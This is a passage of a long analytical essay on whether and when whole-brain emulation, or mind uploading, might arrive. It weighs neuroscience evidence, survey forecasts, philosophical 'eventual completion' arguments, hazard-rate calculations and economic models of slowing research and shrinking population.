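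This figure could change as easily as the one for scanning. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work on average, and by 2021 proofreading one took 19 minutes. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, and a 2023 estimate put correction at over 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Newer software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this brings the cost of correction down to about that of scanning, at least for samples of a few cubic millimetres.

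Another approach, from researchers at the non-profit E11 Bio, makes tracing easier by giving neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, which act as a barcode. If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice, software can recognise it on the other side. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with these barcodes than with a single colour. The method uses viruses to deliver the genes for the proteins, so it is better suited to laboratory mice than to people who have already died.

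### Whether the connections are enough

A finished map shows that one neuron connects to another, but not what the second neuron will do when the first one fires. Miller wrote, in a passage that Freethought Blogs reprinted, that the map might at best give an average strength for each connection. The real strength changes within milliseconds as signals pass and over minutes to years as the animal learns, in a pattern that differs from synapse to synapse. He compared a map of fixed strengths to a description of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

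Miller thought the missing information was in the molecules. A synapse contains more than 1,000 different proteins, and current theories suggest that some of them control how easily it changes. Without this control, a brain would either lose old memories quickly or struggle to form new ones. A model of a particular person would therefore have to include each synapse's strength and its rules for changing.

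The physicist Richard Jones goes further in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He expects somebody to map all the connections of a human brain, perhaps within decades, but he is confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded. He contrasts the brain with the processor in a phone. Engineers can predict exactly what a processor will compute, even though no two are identical atom by atom, because they designed its circuits to work as switches whatever the individual atoms are doing. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect it to have a level at which the molecules stop mattering. Single protein molecules can work as logic gates, switching on or off according to the chemicals around them, and cells processed information this way long before neurons existed. Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to follow the molecules, which is beyond any foreseeable computer.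 He is less sure that uploading will always be impossible, but he doubts it will ever happen.

Myers held that a copy must match his brain molecule by molecule. He added that because the molecules keep moving, someone would have to stop them all in an instant. One of his readers replied that a copy need only resemble him as closely as he resembled himself the night before. Myers answered that the errors in a copy would be scattered through the whole brain and very different from one night's changes. The result would be more like a man who had survived an electric shock and a fall from a building.

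The dispute greatly affects the estimated date. If a scan had to resolve details one nanometre across instead of ten, it would contain a thousand times as many voxels, and one unimproved microscope would need 200 million years, longer than even Miller's "millions". If the microscope's speed doubled every ten years, the scan would take about 237 years. Sharper images would not be enough, though, because electron microscopy reveals little about which proteins are present, and modellers would still have to work out what all those proteins do.

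Those who expect uploading sooner reply that most of this detail probably doesn't matter. Answering Miller, the Brain Preservation Foundation argued that the brain is noisy and has a lot of redundancy, so it is unlikely to depend on individual molecules. Jones agrees that the brain is noisy, and points out that a simulation could imitate the noise with random numbers. He and the foundation disagree about whether a synapse's behaviour can be worked out from a few features that survive in dead tissue, such as its size and the receptors it carries. If it can, modellers could ignore most of the 1,000 proteins.

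The foundation also thinks some details could be replaced with a standard version. It gives the example of perineuronal nets, a mesh of molecules around some neurons that may affect how easily a person learns. Someone revived with average nets might keep every memory and lose only their own way of learning. Whether that would be good enough depends partly on what people want from an upload, so researchers can't settle it with better microscopes.

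The foundation replies that if the molecules do matter, fixatives can lock them in place within minutes of death for later scanning. This answers Myers's demand for a frozen instant better than it answers Miller, because somebody still has to read what the fixative has preserved. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until fine details are visible under a light microscope, and it can also label particular proteins. So far, it has shown just over 20 proteins in one specimen.

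In Skeptic's *Mind Uploading*, Hayworth, the foundation's president, compared uploading to colonising Mars, where reasonable people can disagree about whether the first self-sustaining colony will come in 2050, 2150 or 3050. As evidence that memories have a physical location, he cited experiments in which researchers tagged the neurons that were active while a mouse learned to fear something, then reactivated them with light. The mouse recalled the fear. Researchers also used similar methods to give mice a false memory. These experiments show that particular groups of cells are involved in particular memories, but not how much of each cell a copy would need.

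The evidence about the brain's changing activity is better. During some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 paper, cites this as a reason to think that lasting structures hold long-term memory, though short-term memory may not survive. It also cites roundworms that still showed signs of long-term memory after being frozen. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of the worm researchers co-wrote, notes that nobody has independently repeated that experiment.

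So an uploader probably doesn't need to record what every neuron was doing at one moment, which Myers said was necessary. Recovery from cooling doesn't show how detailed the copy must be, because the patient still has all her own molecules when she wakes.

The fly provides the most direct test of how much a connectome can predict. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the brain emulation report, led a group that modeled more than 127,000 fly neurons and over 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses, and its sign on whether the first neuron was predicted to excite or inhibit others. The group adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value for the whole brain. When they stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons,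 its responses agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming.

That is surprisingly good for a model with almost no molecular detail. But feeding and grooming are instincts that flies share, whereas an upload has to reproduce what one individual has learned. The model's neurons were also silent until stimulated, while a living brain is always active.

Results for the roundworm are less encouraging. Biologists have had a wiring map of its roughly 300 neurons since 1986, but models of the worm still reproduce only certain behaviours. This is partly because its neurons also communicate through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that spread beyond the synapses and don't appear on the map. Worms bred without particular neuropeptides behave abnormally.

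Modellers could fill many of these gaps by recording the living brain before scanning it. In mice, they can record about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons at once, though slowly. The number of neurons recorded at once doubled about every five years for decades, and it has grown faster since optical methods arrived. If the old trend continued, recordings would cover every neuron in a mouse brain in about 30 years. But light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can resolve individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 mm. In people, a single probe has recorded about 100 neurons at once during surgery, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a full recording of a human brain will never be feasible.

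Scanning doesn't have this problem, because a dead brain can be cut up and shared among as many microscopes as funding allows. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to record, scan and model the same individual worms, fish and flies, to learn to predict what a neuron does from how it looks and which molecules it contains. Researchers would then apply what they learned to brains that nobody can record completely. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which details matter "strictly empirical", and nobody has measured how quickly it can be answered.

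Koene would instead build replacements for one part of the brain at a time. In 2011, a team led by Theodore Berger recorded the signals entering and leaving part of a rat's hippocampus during a memory task, and built a chip that gave the same responses. When that part of the hippocampus was disabled, the rats could do the task only with the chip connected. The chip copied what the tissue did without copying its molecules, which supports the view that a lot of detail can be left out. However, it worked for only one function in one task, and the team had to record the healthy tissue first.

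### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists how much detail uploading would require and when it might be achieved. Between August and October 2024, they invited people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people whose work had appeared at a large computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group replied, and one of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so the sample may not be typical. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced the number who took part because they already cared about uploading.

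Miller and Jones disagree with Hayworth about whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than of molecular details, and 70.5% of respondents agreed that they do. But when asked what someone would have to measure to read a memory out of a preserved brain, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The two answers are compatible if the molecules are needed only to work out how strong a connection is.

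The respondents agreed less about whether a preserved brain contains enough information. Asked to imagine an animal's brain preserved perfectly with a fixative and deep cooling, the median respondent gave a 41% chance that somebody could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it. The answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few people gave a figure near the median. For an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories, the median was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded from the animal's brain cells while it was alive. Those recordings are the information that a human upload is least likely to have.

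The question about dates asked by which year there would have been a whole brain emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. An emulation counted only if nobody could tell it from the original by its behaviour. Each person gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident, and these are the medians:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
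| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median respondent thus gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125, about a century after the survey. This fits Marcus's "century or two at most" and is somewhat later than Koene's bet. Nobody could have agreed with Miller's larger figure, because the latest date on offer was 2200, followed only by "Never". This limit doesn't affect the median, because an answer of 10,000 years would fall in the later half just as 2200 does. It may well affect the 90% figure, since some respondents who chose 2200 may have meant something much later.

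The date for the worm is the clearest evidence that these neuroscientists expect the delay to come after a brain has been mapped. They gave even odds that the worm would be emulated by 2045, which is 59 years after biologists published its connectome, so faster microscopes would not have shortened the wait.

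## Will any rate of progress get there in the end?

The last two answers in the 2024 survey of neuroscientists were 2200 and "Never", and Miller's million years would have fallen between them. Several writers have argued that it hardly matters how far off the date is, because a possible technology will eventually arrive if people keep working. Someone who accepts this can be confident that a technology will arrive while being vague about when. The argument matters less for human-level AI than it did, since hardly anyone still expects to wait centuries for that, but much of the case for very late uploading depends on the argument.

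### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless people effectively stop doing research and development, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The piles rise first where people pour, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills up. People will even gain capabilities that nobody tried hard to develop, because better instruments and understanding will eventually reduce the work needed to a tiny effort. Something like this has happened with graphics processors, which engineers developed for video games and neuroscientists now use to simulate billions of neurons.

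Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Uploading would be an example if a copy has to follow the brain's molecules, as Jones suspects, and nobody ever finds a way to measure them all. Alternatively, people might continue doing research but never develop a particular technology. They might lose interest in uploading, for example, if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which Bostrom thinks would give people a life expectancy of about a thousand years. The conjecture might also be true but of no help, because research could stop before every possible technology has been developed.

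He asks people who doubt that radical technologies will ever arrive whether they doubt the feasibility or only the timing. Will it not happen in 50 years, or 200, or "10,000 years?" This distinction fits some sceptics well, such as Miller, who doubts the timing, and Myers, who comes close to doubting that uploading is feasible at all. But a person could think uploading feasible, agree that 10,000 years of steady work would be plenty, and still doubt that it will ever happen, because she doubts that anyone will work steadily for that long.

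### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers makes a similar argument but gives a time frame of centuries. One version of his argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow natural laws; people will have the capacity to emulate this machine within centuries; and if they do emulate it, there will be AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries. To support the second premise, he argues that people could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest physical processes closely enough, and he sees no limit to their progress in doing so.

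In a reply to his critics, Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that could stop people from using a capacity they have. He divides them into situational defeaters, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as a lack of interest or a decision not to build the technology.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought this qualification made the argument empty. After hearing Chalmers speak in New York, he complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that without an analysis of the defeaters the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". In a paper published a year later, Chalmers explains that he does not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. He would be wrong if people worked on emulation for centuries, in peace and with plenty of money, and still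 could not do it, but not if a nuclear war stopped them.

This answers the complaint about logic, but the argument is still hard to use as a forecast, because Chalmers does not estimate how likely the defeaters are. When Prinz suggested that people might destroy themselves first, through disease, weapons or environmental damage, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with the limited conclusion.

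Chalmers does give a rough timetable for the capacity to emulate a brain. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, had objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied that by 2100 researchers would more than likely be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

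He also says he was counting on having centuries to make his premises plausible, so the length of time does matter to him. With a later deadline, researchers have longer to learn how to emulate a brain, but there is also more time in which a war, a shortage or a loss of interest could stop them.

### Harris and Musk

In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave no deadline. He presented two possibilities, that people permanently stop improving intelligent machines or that they keep improving them until the machines are smarter than their makers. Harris argued that the speed of improvement doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", and that Moore's law could fail without changing the outcome. "We just need to keep going", he said, after adding the condition "unless we are interrupted".

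Harris was answering AI researchers who told people not to worry because dangerous AI was 50 or 100 years away. He called this reference to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such machines safely. That is a good reason to start working on safety early, but it doesn't support the claim that the machines will be built.

He thought only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could stop progress for good, and that such an event would be, almost by definition, "the worst thing that's ever happened in human history". But progress might also stop less dramatically if a shrinking population let research fade, as in the innovation pause that worries Hanson. Or people might keep improving their machines by smaller and smaller amounts, a case that neither of his two doors covers.

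The entrepreneur Elon Musk made the same argument about video games at a conference in June 2016. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk says we're probably living in a computer simulation*, he said games will become indistinguishable from reality if one assumes "any rate of improvement at all", even one a thousand times slower than today's. He then asked his listeners to think 10,000 years ahead, a span he called nothing on the evolutionary scale.

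Musk's two numbers, a thousandth of the speed and 10,000 years, don't fit together. At that speed, 10,000 years of progress equals ten years at full speed. If games in 2016 were twenty years away from being indistinguishable from reality, they would be only halfway there after 10,000 years at the slower rate. Musk needed either a longer period or games that were already closer to that point, which his phrase "any rate at all" obscures.

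Musk did allow that progress could be interrupted. The Washington Times (2016) quotes him as saying that people will create such simulations "or civilization ceases to exist". According to *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*, he told Joe Rogan's podcast two years later that either the games will become indistinguishable from reality or civilisation will end, and that "One of those two things will occur". This either-or claim is much less likely to be wrong, but it no longer predicts that the technology will arrive.

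The Conversation raises a different doubt, that a truly lifelike simulation of a city might need a computer the size of a city. If physics rules something out, no rate of progress will achieve it. But a game probably doesn't need such a complete simulation, because it only has to fool the player and can leave out whatever the player isn't looking at.

Musk's conclusion that we probably live in a simulation goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* Bostrom notes that some writers expect the necessary technology within decades, but that his argument works equally well for anyone who thinks it will take "hundreds of thousands of years". The date doesn't matter to his argument because he doesn't claim that humanity will get there. One possibility he leaves open is that civilisations like ours hardly ever last long enough.

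### Progress that continues and still falls short

Racing cyclists could keep breaking records forever without coming near the speed of sound, if their improvements shrank quickly enough. One of Pigliucci's readers joked that, "Absent defeaters of course", cyclists will eventually pedal past the sound barrier if they keep getting faster as they have for a century.

Chalmers considers a case like this for machines that design their successors. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would be better than the one before, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that such a series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument concerns steps of at least a fixed size, and that McDermott had given no reason to expect smaller ones. They were discussing progress beyond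 human level, but the arithmetic also applies to people trying to reach it.

This also applies to Bostrom's box. If someone pours in half as much sand each year as the year before, the total will never exceed twice the first year's amount. A box larger than that will never fill, even if they keep pouring forever.

The same thing can happen when success depends on luck. Suppose researchers have a 1% chance of achieving uploading this year, and that the yearly chance halves every 30 years because the remaining problems are harder or fewer people work on them. The yearly chances for the whole future add up to 0.01 × 30 / ln 2, or about 0.43. The chance that they never succeed is then exp(−0.43), or about 65%, so the chance that they eventually succeed is about 35%. The first century accounts for 32 of those 35 percentage points. If they have still not succeeded after 300 years, they have only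 a 0.04% chance of ever doing so, even if they keep trying forever.

In the second case, the yearly chance also starts at 1% and halves after 30 years, but then declines more slowly, to a third of its starting value after 60 years, a quarter after 90 and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so success is eventually certain. The table compares the two cases.

| Years of work | Chance of success by then, if the yearly chance halves every 30 years | Chance of success by then, if the yearly chance declines more slowly |
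|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28% | 28% |
| 300 | 35% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 35% | 96% |

After 60 years the two declines are practically the same, so even someone who had measured the chances that far would struggle to tell which future to expect. In the slower decline, Harris and Musk could be right, and a forecast of thousands of years would also make sense. In the faster one, the technology would probably never arrive, and if it did, it would almost certainly be within three centuries.

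### A race between success and an ending

These calculations leave out the interruption that Harris and Musk both mention. Let *a* be the chance per year that people achieve the technology, and *e* the chance per year that technological civilisation ends. Both are hazard rates, meaning they apply only while neither event has happened. If they stay constant, the chance that the technology comes first is *a* / (*a* + *e*), and the average wait for the first event is 1 / (*a* + *e*) years, whichever event it is. The numbers below are for illustration.

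| Yearly chance of success | Yearly chance that civilisation ends | Chance of ever succeeding | Average wait when people succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 83% | 83 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 33% | 333 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.05% | 500 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 years |

With one chance in a thousand of succeeding each year, people would take a thousand years on average if nothing could interrupt them. With the risk of interruption, only a third of such civilisations succeed. Those that do take 333 years on average, because the slower ones end before they succeed. A thousandfold slowdown, which Musk thought harmless, lowers the yearly chance of success to one in a million and cuts the chance of ever succeeding from one in three to one in 2,000.

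In the third row, the average wait when a civilisation succeeds is only about 500 years, even though the chance of success is one in a million each year. This is because a civilisation with a 1 in 500 chance of ending each year hardly ever lasts a million years, so the rare successes come early. Under these assumptions, a date a million years away is wrong even for someone who thinks the technology is extremely difficult. The technology will probably never arrive, and if it does, it will be much sooner than that.

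Nobody knows the right value for *e*. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, or about 1 in 1,400 a year. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century, which implies a risk of at least 1 in 144 a year. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 a year, the technology has a 58% chance of arriving before extinction on Leslie's estimate, and at most 13% on Rees's. Leslie based his estimate partly on a controversial argument from probability, and Bostrom suspects that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. But technological civilisation could end without human extinction, and including that risk would make *e* larger.

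Harris is partly right, because if progress and danger both ran ten times slower, the wait would be ten times longer but the chance of success would be the same. That chance depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Hanson's *When Is “Soon”?* makes a similar point about Chalmers's timeframes, and suggests that people should call an event soon relative to some other event that matters. Someone told he will die of cancer "soon" wants to know whether that means before researchers find a cure, or before his children grow up. The wait for a distant technology should be compared with the lifetime of the civilisation that has to develop it.

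The two rates may not be independent. Bostrom expects the greatest dangers of this century to come from new technology, so faster research could raise both rates, and a slower pace might be safer. Prinz (2013) describes an extreme case in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*. He argues that if superintelligent machines are likely, they probably exist already and we are probably living in a simulation they created. They would then probably destroy us before we could build machines that threatened them, so the danger would be greatest just before we succeeded. Chalmers replied that the simulators would probably run most simulations without watching them, and would then have little to fear from anyone inside.

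The danger might also decline over time. If the yearly chance of civilisation ending started at 1 in 500 but halved every century, civilisation would have a 75% chance of lasting for ever. It could then wait a million years for a technology. Bostrom suggests two reasons why civilisation might become this safe after a few dangerous centuries: superintelligent machines could help to plan its future, and people could spread to other planets so that no single disaster would reach everyone. Someone who thinks human-level AI will take thousands of years can't rely on the first reason, so they have to hope that spreading to other planets, or something else, will reduce the danger. If the danger stayed constant, it would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million a year for civilisation to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

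### Plateaus and endless collapse

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four kinds of scenario: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers; a plateau, in which technology stops advancing at roughly its present level or somewhat above it; and posthumanity, in which technology or wealth grows until it radically changes the human condition. He thinks uploading would almost certainly cause such a change. He argues that collapse and plateau both become less likely the further ahead one looks. If he is right, then in the distant future humanity will probably either be extinct or have something like uploading.

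He finds a plateau at the present level especially implausible, because it would mean that humanity reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. He also notes that if the economy keeps growing as it did over the previous half-century, the world will be almost 50 times richer in 2100. This calculation gives his view little independent support, since anyone who expects a plateau denies that growth will continue.

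A higher plateau needs an explanation, and Bostrom considers three. Physical laws might forbid further progress, but they appear to allow technologies far beyond ours. Further progress might also be too difficult. Bostrom replies that if the difficulty consists of many feasible steps, people will complete them given enough time. The obstacle would have to be impossible to solve piece by piece, such as a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts can't be tested separately. It would also have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

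The third possibility is that people decide to stop. Enough of them would have to want this, no country or underground group could be allowed to continue in secret, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. If the authorities enforced it with new methods of surveillance or mind control, those methods might change the human condition too much for it to count as a plateau.

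The reply about feasible steps is weaker than it looks because it depends on having enough time. Suppose the first step takes ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Seventeen steps would then take 1.3 million years, half of it on the last. Every step is feasible and the number of steps is small, but few civilisations in the table above would last long enough to finish. Bostrom discusses the problem that people make the easiest improvements first, but as an objection to a sudden explosion of intelligence, not as a possible cause of a plateau. Diminishing returns from research could cause one without an impassable barrier or a worldwide decision to stop.

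He rejects endless collapse for a different reason. All past collapses were local, and other societies carried on. He finds it hard to think of a global collapse that people would survive but never recover from, though that depends on what the survivors have left to rebuild with. For collapses to repeat for ever, something would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, however it was organised, without ever killing everyone. He thinks this would take a "carefully calibrated" mechanism.

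If each cycle has even a small chance of being the last, the pattern should eventually break. At 1% per cycle, the chance of a break is 63% within 100 cycles and 99% within 500. Bostrom adds the condition that the chance per cycle must not converge to zero too quickly, the same condition that separates the two columns in the table of yearly chances. He also says that the pattern can break in either direction. A civilisation could leave the cycle by going extinct, so an eventual break does not show that every rate of progress gets there in the end.

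Recovery from collapse improves the chance of success. If a share *r* of collapses is followed by a full recovery, only the rest end progress for good, and the chance of success becomes *a* / (*a* + *e*(1 − *r*)). With *a* at 1 in 1,000 and *e* at 1 in 500, recovering from nine in every ten collapses raises the chance of success from 33% to 83%. For a technology with one chance in a million each year, the same recovery rate gives only a 0.5% chance, and civilisation would have to recover from 999 of every 1,000 collapses for the chance to reach a third. This calculation ignores the centuries spent rebuilding, which lengthen the wait and expose the survivors to other dangers.

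The argument therefore works against someone who accepts that a technology is possible, that the chance of developing it will not shrink too fast and that nothing will permanently end the work, but who still says it will never arrive. It can't show when the technology will arrive. The argument depends mostly on the premise that people will keep trying and that their efforts will keep producing some progress. Harris supports this premise by citing how much people value intelligence and how badly they want to cure diseases such as Alzheimer's. These are good reasons to expect people to keep trying, but they don't show how much each further century of work will achieve.

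### How long a stored brain can wait

The rate of progress matters to a person whose brain is in storage even if civilisation is safe, because the storage may fail before the technology arrives. Companies go bankrupt, equipment breaks and laws change. The table gives the chance that a stored brain survives different waits, assuming a constant yearly risk of losing it.

| Length of wait | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 0.1% a year |
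|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 90% |
| 200 years | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 years | 0.005% | 37% |
| 10,000 years | effectively zero | 0.005% |

If each stored brain has a 1% chance of being lost each year, about one in 22,000 lasts a thousand years. Such a store could be worth something to a person who expects uploading by 2125, as the median neuroscientist in the survey did. It would be almost worthless over the shortest wait Miller had in mind, and a store ten times as reliable would be almost worthless after 10,000 years.

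Recovery from a collapse also helps living people more than those whose brains are in storage. A later society can rediscover how to make microscopes, but it can't restore a brain that decayed because nobody was left to keep it cold. In a thought experiment about relations between distant generations, Hanson imagined people preserving brains in plastic at room temperature and their descendants reviving them millions of years later. He simply assumed that this was feasible. A brain preserved in plastic would not need electricity, but people would still have to keep it rather than throw it away.

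If *s* is the yearly chance of losing the brain for reasons other than the end of civilisation, the chance that it is still in storage when the technology arrives is *a* / (*a* + *e* + *s*). With *a* at 1 in 1,000 and *e* at 1 in 500, that chance is about 8% if *s* is 1%, 25% if *s* is 0.1%, and 33% if storage never fails. Raising it above 33% would require faster research or a safer civilisation.

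## What keeps technological progress going, and could it stall for centuries?

The calculations so far simply assumed how the yearly chance of success would change over time. Economists who study long-run growth try to explain what drives technological progress. They treat technology as something researchers produce, and ask how much progress a given amount of research yields. In one standard model, technology improves at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. That number can't keep growing for long in a shrinking population, and the world's population will probably start to shrink this century.

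### Why steady progress needs ever more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is how much technological progress a given amount of research effort yields. Bloom and colleagues count progress in percentages, so an idea that raises output by 1% counts the same in a rich economy as in a poor one. If research productivity never changed, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at, say, 2% a year for ever. Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 has this property. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, objected in 1995 that research in the United States had expanded enormously without any rise in growth. He proposed a model in which each idea can be harder to find than the last. In the notation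 of Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, it amounts to:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R* × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, this is Romer's model. If β is positive, research productivity falls as technology advances. Technology then grows at a constant exponential rate only if *R* rises as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>, so the number of researchers must also grow exponentially, at β times the growth rate of technology.

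Bloom and colleagues found evidence of this almost everywhere they looked. To estimate research effort, they divided spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that growth of about 35% a year took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending showed productivity falling by a factor of 8 to 26 over the period. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

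Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the increase in research, since growth slowed by less than half. National figures can be misleading because a larger economy has more products to improve and may spread its researchers more thinly across them, so Bloom and colleagues also studied single products such as chips and wheat.

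Research effort on chips grew 6.8% a year while density grew 35%, which implies a β of about 0.2. Each doubling of density took about 15% more researchers than the one before. The table applies the same equation to future doublings and ignores physical limits.

| Further doublings | Researchers increase by 6.8% a year | Number of researchers stays the same | Number of researchers halves every 60 years |
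|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 43 years | 59 years |
| 25 | 50 years | about 430 years | never |
| 50 | 100 years | about 13,000 years | never |

If the number of researchers stayed the same, progress would never stop, but fifty doublings of chip density would take about 13,000 years instead of a century. A forecaster who assumed that research stops expanding could therefore get a wait as long as Miller's thousands of years from an ordinary growth model. If the number of researchers halved every 60 years, chip density would double only about 14 more times, however long people kept working.

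### Whether ideas are really getting harder to find

Some economists doubt that exponential growth is the right standard. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times the original density, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first did. An OECD essay makes a similar point about American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research on corn stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Ideas became no harder to find if progress is measured in bushels, even though percentage growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1%.

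The right measure of progress for a forecast depends on what remains to be done. The largest brain sample mapped so far would have to double in volume about 18 times to reach the size of a whole human brain. If the mapped volume instead grew by one cubic millimetre each year, getting there would take over a million years.

Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth, when ideas could be plentiful and still do less for growth than they used to. Fort and colleagues therefore counted patents, using records of all private American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose, as did breakthrough patents per dollar. Companies whose patents grew faster also saw their sales per worker grow faster, and this link did not weaken over the period. The part of growth that a company's own patents don't explain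 declined, and Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas.

Patents cover only some ideas, and may not cover the ones that matter most for growth. But if Fort and colleagues are right, a change in policy might reverse the slowdown, which would be much harder if researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Whatever the reason, the economy has still needed more and more research for each percentage point of growth.

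### What happens when the population shrinks

A country can get more researchers by moving people out of other jobs. Much of the 23-fold increase in American research effort must have come from this, because the population grew far less. But the share of people doing research can't rise forever, and once it stops, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that if the population declines instead, standard models predict that living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes. Governments might try to prevent this by encouraging people to have more children, but he also finds that if they wait too long, even the best policy can leave a society trapped in the same decline.

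Birth rates have already fallen from 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to MIT. The Financial Times' *A shrinking world will turn our problems upside down* reports that the United Nations now gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century. The UN projects that a sustained decline will begin in the second half of the century.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that people are probably already having too few children to replace themselves. The population can still grow for decades because the large generations born earlier are still having children. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found a country-specific downward trend in fertility in 219 of them, with none levelling off, according to the abstract of their 2026 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking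 World* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde told The Pennsylvania Gazette that anyone aged 55 or under would probably live to see the world's population fall.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson derives a deadline from this prospect in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the amount of innovation in any period is roughly proportional to the world's total economic output in that period. This fits Jones's model if research takes a fixed share of output, because in that model the level of technology depends only on the total research people have done, not on when they did it.

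Hanson compares two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every *D* years, and in *T* years it produces (*D* / ln 2) × (2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup> − 1) times its starting annual output. The other halves every *H* years, and over its whole infinite future it produces *H* / ln 2 times its starting annual output. Setting the two totals equal gives:

*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *H*/*D*)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If it eventually halves every 60 years, the term in brackets is 3.51, its base-2 logarithm is 1.81, and *T* is about 43. So the entire decline would bring only as much innovation as 43 more years of growth. Hanson supposes that growth lasts another 30 years before the decline starts, so the total innovation would equal about 73 years of growth. The table shows his results for three rates of decline.

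| Halving time of the economy | Children per woman, according to Hanson | Innovation during the decline | Total, including 30 years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 120 years | 1.68 | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

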